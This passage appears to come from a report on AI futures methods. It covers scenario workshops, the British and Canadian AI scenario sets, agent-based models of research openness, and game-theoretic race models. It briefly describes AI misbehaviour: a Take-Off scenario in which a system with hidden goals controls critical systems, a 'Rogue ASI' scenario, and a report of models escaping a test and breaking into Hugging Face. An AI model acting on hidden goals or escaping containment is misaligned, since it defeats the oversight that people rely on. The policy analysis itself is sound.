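Choosing the axes took so long that the groups never turned their notes into proper stories or discussed how a policy would fare across all four worlds. Brundage later tried a version of that policy test himself on two influential analyses, the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and Ryan Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017). He searched them for terms related to terrorism, crime and international co-operation. Neither mentioned terrorists, and crime came up only in connection with criminal justice and war crimes. Both briefly discussed cybersecurity. The White House report favoured engaging with other countries, but said little about ideas such as a CERN for AI or joint control of computing hardware.

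Brundage took these gaps as a sign that the scenarios could expose weaknesses in existing plans. But a word search only shows which subjects an author left out. A stress test would examine, for example, how much of the advice to engage with other countries would still apply in a world of export and travel controls. The gap on terrorism is also weak evidence for scenario planning in particular, because he had spent two days in February discussing terrorists' use of AI with three dozen specialists and could have noticed the omission without a matrix.

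The group was also narrow. Most participants were white, male and expert, and Brundage had chosen them largely because they already took part in discussions of AI's future and could easily get to Oxford. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that too narrow a choice of participants gives a partial view. Too broad a choice can make an exercise unmanageable, but the Oxford workshop, with 11 people, was far from that point.

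The workshop also did not serve a specific decision, though Brundage himself stresses that scenarios should. Its stated purpose was to inform future research, and the only follow-up was the second survey and some individual conversations. This is a common failing. An article in strategy+business reports practitioners' complaints that scenario planning has shrunk to a workshop of three or four days, after which people return to business as usual.

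### Experiments on scenario exercises

Larger experiments help to explain the flat confidence scores from Oxford. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied three workshops at American transport agencies. They wrote the scenarios in advance, so participants could spend the day judging real proposals for roads, railways and ports. At one workshop, experts' mean confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 is certainty. Yet 69.5 percent of the individual judgements had changed, because some experts had become more confident and others less. Individual changes could have cancelled out in the Oxford scores too.

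The 69.5 percent figure also calls for caution because it includes any move on a seven-point confidence scale, and people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers. Without a control group, it is unclear how many would have changed their answers anyway.

The direction in which answers changed is better evidence. In a third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the share of answers favouring it fell from 65 to 50 percent after the experts considered several scenarios. Collingridge advised keeping options open, so this shift towards flexibility is probably the most useful effect a scenario exercise could have for AI policy.

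Experiments with students have had mixed results. In 1993, Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests lower confidence. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident than a control group about forecasts for fifty years ahead.

More recently, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had players run a simulated business in which they had to change strategy to succeed. They found that scenario analysis helped players change by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, but that the effect depended on how well the players had been doing.

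Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine different ways Canada might break up or stay together. The average expert's probabilities for all the possible outcomes then added up to 158 percent instead of 100, according to Econlib (2006). The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, and the open-minded specialists did worst.

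A known bias probably explains this. Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but a detailed story is easier to picture and so feels more likely. Schoemaker thought scenarios might work by using this bias to counteract overconfidence. That may help a manager who can imagine only one future, but it is a poor way to estimate probabilities. Organisers who want both scenarios and forecasts should collect the forecasts first, or at least check afterwards that the probabilities still add up to 100 percent.

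## Scenario exercises by the British and Canadian governments

Participants in the 2017 Oxford scenario workshop ran out of time before testing any policies against their four scenarios. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which supports Britain's chief scientific adviser, built a set of AI scenarios for testing policies, and it published a second set in June 2026. The Canadian government helped to run a smaller exercise on national security in 2025. Both exercises started with about thirty possible futures but used very different methods to choose among them.

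### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science worked quickly in 2023 because Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government attended workshops or reviewed drafts. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the office began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would co-operate. It then described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 (2⁵) possible futures, too many to use.

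The office shortened the list using general morphological analysis, a method for problems with several related factors that are hard to quantify. An analyst lists the possible outcomes for each factor, then checks whether each pair of outcomes could occur together. If a pair couldn't, she removes every future that contains it.

Suppose there are only three factors, each of which can be high or low: AI's capability, its use by employers and the number of jobs lost to it. These give eight possible futures. Heavy job losses are hard to reconcile with low use of AI by employers, so the analyst rules out that pair of values. This removes two futures, one with high capability and one with low, and leaves six. If she also decides that weak AI could not replace many workers, she removes one more, leaving five. The office's five factors give 32 futures and 40 pairs to judge, and ruling out a single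 pair removes eight futures.

The method depends on those judgements. A few very large employers could shed many workers while most firms hardly used AI, in which case the first pair should have been kept. Checking only pairs can also miss a contradiction among three outcomes. AI that can do nearly all office work might cause few job losses if nobody used it, and heavily used AI might cause few if it could do only narrow tasks. But it is much harder to believe that AI could be both highly capable and heavily used and still cause few job losses.

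This process left 13 futures, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they chose on those criteria, a future's selection is little guide to how likely it is. The office had ruled out any largely favourable scenario, and none of the five scored above 3 out of 5 for global co-operation. A department could use the scenarios to test a policy against several kinds of trouble, but not to find out whether the policy would waste money if things went well.

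### The 2026 revision

The office kept most of this structure in the second set, which it produced with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), six critical uncertainties each have a scale from 1 to 5. The scores below come from the scenario descriptions (the charts differ slightly):

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global co-operation |
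|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the office thought plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than 2026's.

The scenarios follow three trajectories for capability. In the first, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. In Slow Burn, the stock market also falls, the public opposes AI, and employers give it little freedom to act. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses turn to cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. Chinese models become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe, and criminals and hostile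 states exploit the open models too.

In the second trajectory, AI can do most of what a remote worker can do. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most of the work, earlier accidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards, and new jobs replace many of the old ones. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, employers automate whole jobs, and unemployment reaches recession levels while the profits go abroad.

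Take-Off is the only scenario on the third trajectory. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task. The United States controls the best systems and China is close behind. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training, and its operators, in their hurry, have given it control of critical systems.

Labour displacement was originally treated as part of how widely people used AI, but it became a separate uncertainty after reviewers commented on the first set. The change makes it easier to distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. They have the same capability score and nearly the same adoption score, so they would have looked much more alike on the old scale, even though AI mainly helps workers in one and mainly replaces them in the other. The Oxford workshop benefited similarly from separating competition from military interest.

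The office wrote both sets "policy off", meaning that they contain no new action by the British government. This lets a department test what a new policy, such as a licensing law, would add. The drawback is that the scenarios describe a government that does nothing through years of mass unemployment, which the office itself calls implausible. The 2026 set also departs from the rule in Augmented Growth, where the countries that have agreed on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. The British government must have acted to reach that agreement, so a department that tests a safety policy in this scenario will find part of the policy already in place.

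### A retraining scheme in five futures

The office suggests asking the same questions about a policy in each scenario: what would make it easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would consider it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the government would need to change now. For example, ministers could ask these questions about a hypothetical plan to pay for a year's retraining for office workers who lose their jobs to AI, using the conditions described in each scenario.

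In Slow Burn, the scheme is cheap because AI displaces few people, mostly in junior jobs. But many employers respond to AI by hiring less, and the scheme would turn away graduates who have never been hired because they have no lost job to show. In Open Frontier, banks, technology companies and professional firms lay off junior staff and some managers. Most find other work at lower pay, and well-paid new jobs, such as auditing AI systems, are scarce. Retraining helps, but if everyone trains for those jobs, most will not get one.

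The scheme faces the easiest conditions in the Augmented Growth scenario, where it is also needed least. Unemployment is stable, so few people qualify, and many of those who do would have found work anyway. The people in greater need still have jobs, but they now spend their days directing AI agents and their own skills are fading.

The scheme fails in Transformation Economy, where only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Retraining all of them would still leave half unemployed because there aren't enough jobs. The remaining jobs need manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so a year of training in data analysis would be wasted. Income tax receipts also fall as welfare spending rises, so funding runs short when applications peak. Take-Off has the same shortage of jobs but a fast-growing economy, so the government could probably afford the scheme if it taxed the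 owners of capital. However, a deceptive AI system controls critical systems in that scenario, which would be a more urgent problem for ministers than retraining.

The test suggests several changes that don't depend on knowing which future will occur. The scheme should admit people who have never been hired and people still in work. It should offer more courses in care, construction and other hands-on jobs, which AI threatens least in all five futures. Since training cannot create jobs, the government should also prepare a separate system of income support that expands if unemployment passes a set level.

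A licence for developers of powerful models is easiest to administer in Transformation Economy, where there are only two companies to license, although Britain would have little leverage over them. It is hardest in Open Frontier, where anybody can download a capable foreign model. No scenario in the 2026 set combines rapid progress with freely available powerful models, since every scenario with a capability score above 1 scores 3 or less for distribution. The 2023 set had one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for both. The office merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped, but in Take-Off the main developers have stopped publishing their weights. This gap might lead a department that tested licensing against the new set to conclude that open models would undermine it only if progress slowed.

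### What departments did with them

The office states that departments across government used the first set of scenarios to test policies and that the set was in regular demand. It does not name any policy that changed as a result, and "used" could mean anything from a short discussion to a revised budget. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, helped with workshops for the second set, which is good evidence of interest.

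The Government Office for Science describes only one case in detail, in which the Department of Health and Social Care used the new set of scenarios. Its officials adapted the scenarios to health and care, interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them, and analysed the transcripts. They wanted to find weaknesses in existing strategies and identify actions that would work in several futures. The published account covers their method but not the weaknesses they found.

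The department's choice of scenarios is questionable. It treated highly capable AI as a certainty and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reasoning that advanced AI will exist and that the strategic question is how the health system uses it. That is defensible on capability, especially after the progress of 2026. But the department also meant to keep adoption as an uncertainty, and all three scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption. When it dropped Slow Burn, it lost the only future in which hospitals hardly use AI because patients distrust it and lawyers worry about liability. A plan that relies on AI to make up for a shortage of doctors would pass the department's test but could still fail if hospitals hardly used AI.

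### The delay and the events of 2026

The Government Office for Science dated its first full report January 2024 but did not publish it until 28 April 2025. Some of the material had come out much earlier. In October 2023, the office wrote a discussion paper for the summit that included a range of scenarios to 2030, and its annex set out five of them with the main policy issues in each. The delay therefore mostly affected the report's evidence, its instructions for testing policies and the results of discussions with 32 members of the public.

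Parts of the report were out of date when it was published after a fifteen-month delay. Its planning template had columns for "now", "next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030, but by publication "next year" fell after 2025, so the columns were out of order. The low end of the capability scale described systems that only respond when prompted, while by April 2025 companies were already selling agents that could operate a computer. Nobody has measured the harm from the delay. Officials may have had the report before its release, so the delay probably mainly affected the businesses and local authorities that the office had named as other possible users.

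Events since June 2026 do not match any one scenario. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. This was about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Slow Burn and Open Frontier remain possible, since progress in both slows only after 2028.

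The OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face are a mild version of the rogue systems in Open Frontier. On 12 June, three days before the office published the new set, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, much as it controls allies' access in Take-Off. Open models have stayed close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The 2026 set has no scenario that combines rapid progress with open models close behind, and a department using the set now would benefit from adding one.

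The office expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios, so almost no course of events could prove the set wrong. This matters little when the scenarios are used to test a policy, but it means that a partial match with actual events is not evidence that the office chose its scenarios well.

### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry met in Ottawa for a one-day exercise. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, organised it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026).

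They used three variables: five possible rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). These give 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota then picked five themselves, looking for extreme risks that governments had neglected:

- In "AI Stall", progress almost stops, but AI spreads through the economy and criminals misuse it.
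- In "Precarious Precipice", AI is powerful and may be one discovery away from AGI.
- "Hypercompetition" has two or more superintelligent systems, far beyond human ability, under the control of rival companies or states.
- "Hyperpower" has only one such system, and whoever controls it can dominate everyone else.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence.

Morphological analysis would probably have removed two of these, Hypercompetition and Hyperpower. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence developed by 2030, but they kept both scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome, and someone should ask what would happen if they succeeded. That is a good reason, and it shows a limit of the British method, which may exclude a future that powerful people are trying to build because experts consider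 it incoherent.

One group discussed a superintelligence controlled by China. Some participants called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group identified no benefits. Several thought American control would be less dangerous because the United States was an ally with similar values. Then someone asked what would happen if American politics changed. Some replied that Canada would have to hope to stay on good terms with the United States. The question exposed an assumption behind the comparison, and scenario exercises are meant to make participants examine such assumptions. The published summary does not show whether anyone's view changed.

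Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted the possible responses into "no regrets" policies, which are useful in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The no-regrets policies include support for displaced workers, including retraining, and the necessary bets include emergency plans for shutting down a rogue system. Governments would normally begin with the no-regrets policies and only prepare the necessary bets, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend implementing both as soon as possible because the stakes are high and the costs of acting now are "relatively modest".

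They do not estimate those costs, and some of the bets conflict. The bet for AI Stall is to speed up AI adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while one of the bets for Precarious Precipice is to agree on international limits on adoption. A government can prepare for both futures but cannot carry out both bets at once. To choose between them, it needs some idea of which future is more likely, which the exercise was designed not to assess.

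### Whether to attach probabilities

The British office declined to estimate how likely its scenarios were. It argues that under deep uncertainty, more data and calculation will not settle that question. The scenarios can also overlap or follow one another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so any exact combination is very unlikely. A minister told that Take-Off had a probability of 0.1 percent might wrongly conclude that she could ignore everything in it.

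Assigning probabilities to scenarios can also make the exercise less useful, because people who know which future is most likely tend to plan for that one. Tetlock also found with his Canadian scenarios that experts who have just imagined several futures in detail are bad at estimating how likely each one is.

Readers who aren't given probabilities will guess them, and may assume that an outcome is more likely if more scenarios include it. Three of the five Canadian scenarios include superintelligence by 2030, compared with at most one of the five British ones. The difference reflects how the organisers chose the scenarios and is not evidence that Canadians think superintelligence by then is more likely. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which range from a new "AI winter" to an "intelligence explosion", were also chosen partly to provoke thought.

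Organisers and users of scenarios also judge likelihood, though they don't call it that. When the British health department left out scenarios of slow progress, it in effect gave them a probability of zero. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare. This argument relies on probability, and it works only if the preparations cost little enough for a 5 percent chance to justify them.

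Officials often need only a rough probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing the expandable income support described above would cost £1 billion, and that having it ready would save £20 billion if mass unemployment came and nothing otherwise. The preparation is worth its cost if the chance of mass unemployment is above 5 percent, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. An adviser who puts the chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent should both support the plan. If their estimates were 2 and 10 percent, only the second should support it, and better forecasts would be worth paying for.

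This approach assigns probabilities to particular conditions, such as unemployment above a certain level, but not to the scenario narratives. The three British capability trajectories would be a good place to start, because the office could define them so that exactly one must occur, and British policy has little influence over which one does. LEAP asked a similar question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Job losses in Britain would be harder to forecast because they depend on what the government does. Forecasters would have to be told whether to assume the inaction built into the scenarios or to predict how ministers would respond.

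## A simulation of openness among AI developers

Brundage had hoped to use the results of a computer simulation in his scenario planning, but the simulation never worked well enough. He built it with David Kristoffersson, who helped with the programming and design. They wanted to know how openness, meaning how freely AI developers share their research, and different ways of sharing affect who ends up with the most capable AI.

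### How an agent-based model works

The simulation was an agent-based model, a program in which simulated actors, called agents, follow fixed rules. The modeller chooses the rules and starting conditions, then runs the program to see what happens as the agents interact. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a famous example in 1971. His agents were households that were content to live in a mixed area and moved only if too few of their neighbours were like them. The simulated neighbourhoods still became sharply segregated, even though no household wanted this.

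Researchers often use these models to study how co-operation develops and how information spreads, so openness seemed a suitable subject. The invented release decision needed only one line of algebra. But when dozens of developers differ in wealth, learn from one another and make new discoveries every year, probably no formula gives the outcome, so the modeller has to run the program.

Each developer in the openness model had a level of capability and a preference about how to use it. At each step, developers did new research and shared all, some or none of it. After a set number of steps, the program calculated how capability was distributed among them.

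### An example with two developers

The hardest part of building the simulation was deciding how sharing affects developers' capabilities. Brundage asked what would happen if two developers with capabilities of 10 and 20 shared everything. Raising both to 30 would overstate the effect, because they probably know many of the same things already, and research is of limited use to a developer without the staff and hardware to apply it.

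He and Kristoffersson therefore programmed several rules. Under "Leader", everyone rises to the highest level that anyone shares. Under "All", everyone reaches the sum of the shared levels. Under "Proportional gain from all", each developer gains part of what the others share, some more than others. They also divided capability into a fixed part, such as hardware money and staff skill, and a shareable part, such as algorithms and code.

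To compare the results, they used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount. For two developers, it is the difference between their capabilities divided by twice the total, so capabilities of 10 and 20 give 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17. The highest possible value for two developers is 0.5.

Suppose that the smaller developer's 10 consists of 4 fixed and 6 shareable, and the larger developer's 20 consists of 12 fixed and 8 shareable. (This split is invented.) Different sharing rules then give:

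| Effect of sharing | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Both rise to the leader's total | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Both reach the sum of the totals | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Both shareable parts rise to 8 | 12 | 20 | 0.125 |
| The smaller developer absorbs a quarter of its rival's shareable part, the larger one absorbs all | 12 | 26 | 0.18 |

A government that wants to narrow the gap might consider a law requiring developers to publish their research. If both developers rise to the leader's total or reach the sum, the law eliminates the gap. If only the shareable parts become equal, the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. If the larger developer is much better at using what its rival publishes, the law widens the gap to 14.

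The government might do better to pay for hardware and training. Raising the smaller developer's fixed part from 4 to 12, with no sharing, would give totals of 18 and 20 and a Gini of about 0.03. As in the invented release decision, the right policy depends on an assumption that is easy to leave unstated, in this case the sharing rule.

### Why the project was never finished

The model had too many parameters. Brundage mentions two starting distributions for each kind of capability, three sharing rules and three patterns of growth (linear, exponential and S-shaped). These choices give 36 versions of the model before any numbers are chosen. He ran the model over a range of settings, looking for results that held in most of them, but many of the results were obviously implausible, so agreement among them would have meant little.

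Capabilities often exploded. This can easily happen under the "All" rule because it counts a rival's copy of the same knowledge as new knowledge. Two developers who start with 10 and 20 both have 30 after sharing once, 60 after sharing twice and 15,360 after ten rounds, although neither has discovered anything. A programming error had a similar effect by sometimes adding a developer's own shared research back to its capability.

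No data existed to set the simulation's values, such as how much of a published result another developer can absorb. Brundage also looked for a model of openness in another technical field that he could adapt directly, and found none. He could have borrowed at least one idea from economics, where Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm's own research determines how much it can learn from other firms. That would have been a good reason to start with unequal absorption and leave out the other sharing rules, although it would not have supplied figures for AI.

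There was also no agreed measure of a good outcome. The Gini coefficient is zero whether both developers have a capability of 20 or both have 30, but a malicious developer could do more harm with 30. If a capability of 15 is enough to automate serious cyberattacks and the smaller developer is careless, equality at 20 would be more dangerous than the original gap. The model could represent this, because the preference assigned to each developer could stand for malice or concern for safety. Careful developers could then share only with one another, which might increase inequality but still be safer. The program could calculate both effects, but somebody would have to decide how much inequality to accept for the extra safety.

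The model influenced no policy decision. Brundage still thought the failure useful because it made him answer questions that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked. The written debate had mostly considered whether openness was desirable. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, for example, distinguishes openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and assesses the likely consequences. A programmer also has to specify how much each recipient already knows and how much of the new information it can use. Similar questions about who could use a published system arose in practice with GPT-2.

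Most of this benefit came from writing down the rules rather than running the program. The two-developer example raises many of the same questions using only arithmetic. A second attempt could start with that example and add a parameter only when the simpler version clearly gives a wrong answer.

### Calibration and validation since 2025

Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values so that its output matches observed data. Validation means checking the model against evidence, preferably evidence not used for calibration. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model must reproduce observed data before it can be useful for policy. Its method, history matching, discards parameter values whose output is too far from the data. Modellers of AI governance have seldom had suitable data to match.

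Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, came closest to the openness model. They simulated six AI companies, 2,000 users and a government, and set the companies' starting positions from public information such as benchmark scores and market shares. OpenAI, for example, starts with a technology level of 95 and 35 percent of the market, and DeepSeek with 91 and 3 percent. Zhang and Zhang call this a "stylized calibration". The term is fair because the method makes the starting positions roughly realistic but does not test how the simulated market changes.

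Their model also contains a sharing rule, chosen for mathematical convenience. Each company learns from the sum of what its rivals share, multiplied by its own openness. OpenAI has an openness of 0.3 and DeepSeek 0.8, so DeepSeek learns from the same published research more than two and a half times as fast. A completely closed company would learn nothing, although in reality its staff can read other companies' papers. If the rule instead let closed companies learn freely, secrecy would disadvantage them less, and subsidies for openness might have a different effect.

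In the simulation, support for open-source models raised an index of social welfare by 2.5 percent, while a package of several policies raised it by 13.2 percent. Zhang and Zhang found the same ranking when they changed the number of users and runs. Those checks make it unlikely that chance produced the ranking, but they don't test whether the ranking depends on the sharing rule.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms under regulations written as computer code. The model covers regulation in general, not AI in particular. The firms' costs and the harm they cause are "not estimated from a real sector", so the simulation varies seven parameters together to test whether a mechanism could work. Clearer rules increased the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit from 37 to 41 percent. An earlier version could have shown this clustering even if firms had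 not changed their conduct, because less noise in the regulator's measurements made them appear closer to the limit. The published version therefore tracks firms' real conduct separately from the measurements.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that simulation is valuable for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. That is a reasonable aim, but an unexpected result may come from a mistake in the program, as some of the exploding capabilities did in the openness model. Outside evidence helps a modeller tell whether this has happened.

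*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The data from 338 participants did not support the hypotheses registered in advance. Further analysis suggested that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so. The paper also presents a model, fitted to the experimental data, in which some simulated players copy their rival's last move. The model fitted best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

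This is a better basis for behaviour rules than the modeller's intuition. But the rules came from the same experiment as the data used to fit them, so the good fit is not an independent test. Players in a short game may also behave differently from companies with boards, investors and regulators.

Other modellers have replaced written rules with language models, which read a description of the situation and decide what to do. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) cites simulations of epidemics, social media and whole economies that use this approach. The choice of agent can change the result. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played developers, regulators and users, and were less trusting and less co-operative than conventional game-theoretic agents.

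A language model can also give a plausible answer without understanding the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models with 41 short questions before interpreting their choices in a simulated AI race. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the current position or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Pham and colleagues also compared whole sequences of moves with human data, because two players can choose unsafe development equally often for different reasons. The validation is careful, but the human data come from the same kind of laboratory game, so they can't show how real AI companies behave.

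Outsiders often lack the information to carry out such checks. Tucker, Belfrage and colleagues (2025), in *The transparency imperative*, found that agent-based models are frequently inadequately documented. Brundage and Kristoffersson did at least put their code online.

### Whether open-weight models could supply the data

In 2017 there was little systematic data on what happened after a developer shared a powerful model. Many developers have since published model weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the numbers of open-weight models and their creators have grown faster since 2023 than those of closed models and their creators. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its study period.

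These data could set some values in an openness model, such as the developers' starting levels and how quickly open models catch up, but they do not identify the sharing rule. Suppose the smaller developer in the example rises from 10 to 12 while the larger one stays at 20. The smaller developer may have learned 2 units' worth of algorithms from its rival, or it may have bought better hardware and learned nothing. The gap is 8 either way, but a law requiring publication would have helped only in the first case.

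The scale of measurement is also a problem, because a Gini coefficient makes sense only if zero means no capability, and benchmark scores have no natural zero. The six technology levels that Zhang and Zhang use run from 90 to 96 and give a Gini of 0.013, which suggests almost perfect equality. If zero capability corresponded to a score of 75, the bottom of their stated range, the same companies would have a Gini of 0.068, about five times as high. A modeller could avoid this problem by measuring the gap between companies in months.

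The fixed part of capability also remains hard to measure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release, notes that differences in computing power, expertise, language and organisation can preserve inequality even after everyone has access to the weights. A company that can run a new model may still have to rework its software before using it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how investment in prompts, safeguards and automated workflows makes it costly to switch models.

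A useful study would compare developers that have similar hardware and staff but differ in whether they can use a newly released model, perhaps because of its licence. If those with access improved faster, the difference would estimate how much they had absorbed. Repeating the comparison among small and large developers would show whether the large ones absorb more, as they do in the last row of the table. Researchers would need to start collecting records before the release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls for such records, covering release decisions, who receives access, available substitutes and how long defenders take to put protections in place.

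## Game-theoretic models of an AI race

The developers in Brundage and Kristoffersson's simulation followed fixed rules for sharing research and never considered how their rivals might respond. Game theory studies choices that take those responses into account. A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each possible outcome. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing their own choice while the others kept theirs. A Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. For example, two shops may both open on Sundays because either would lose customers by closing alone, even though they earn no more than if both closed.

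In models of an AI race, the players are usually companies or states, and they choose how much safety to give up for speed.

### Safety traded for speed

Many later papers build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

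A higher *µ* means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a team gains at most 1 point by dropping every precaution, so skill mostly decides the contest. If *µ* is 0.5, dropping precautions can outweigh any difference in skill.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. An enmity of 0 means that a team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means that it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

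Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains *sed*/*µ*. But it also adds *d* to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which costs *d*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

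*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

up to the maximum of 1. With *µ* = 2, five teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.3, because above that the runner-up could overtake it by abandoning nearly all precautions. With *µ* = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

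| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception arises when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

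Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should merge, build trust and favour technical approaches in which being reckless brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to study another remedy, in which developers promise to share extremely large profits. Such a promise would make losing the race less bad for a team, much as lower enmity does.

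"Racing to the Precipice", which introduced the original model, describes as surprising its finding that information increases the danger. That result depends on each team choosing only once. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but it cannot slow down after seeing the rival do so. In models where developers can respond to each other, transparency often helps.

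### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Much of the policy debate uses simpler games with two players and two choices. Suppose each of two developers can co-operate by working carefully or defect by racing. One developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival co-operates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 2 |

This game is a Stag Hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both developers co-operate and one where both race, because each does best by matching the other's choice.

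Let *p* be the probability that the rival will co-operate. Co-operating is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Co-operating is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that puts the probability at 60 percent expects 2.4 from co-operating and 2.6 from racing, so it races, although both developers would prefer that both co-operate. At 70 percent it would co-operate.

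If the payoff for defecting on a co-operator rises from 3 to 5, defecting is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. This exceeds the 4*p* from co-operating by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 because *p* cannot be more than 1. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both developers race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by co-operating.

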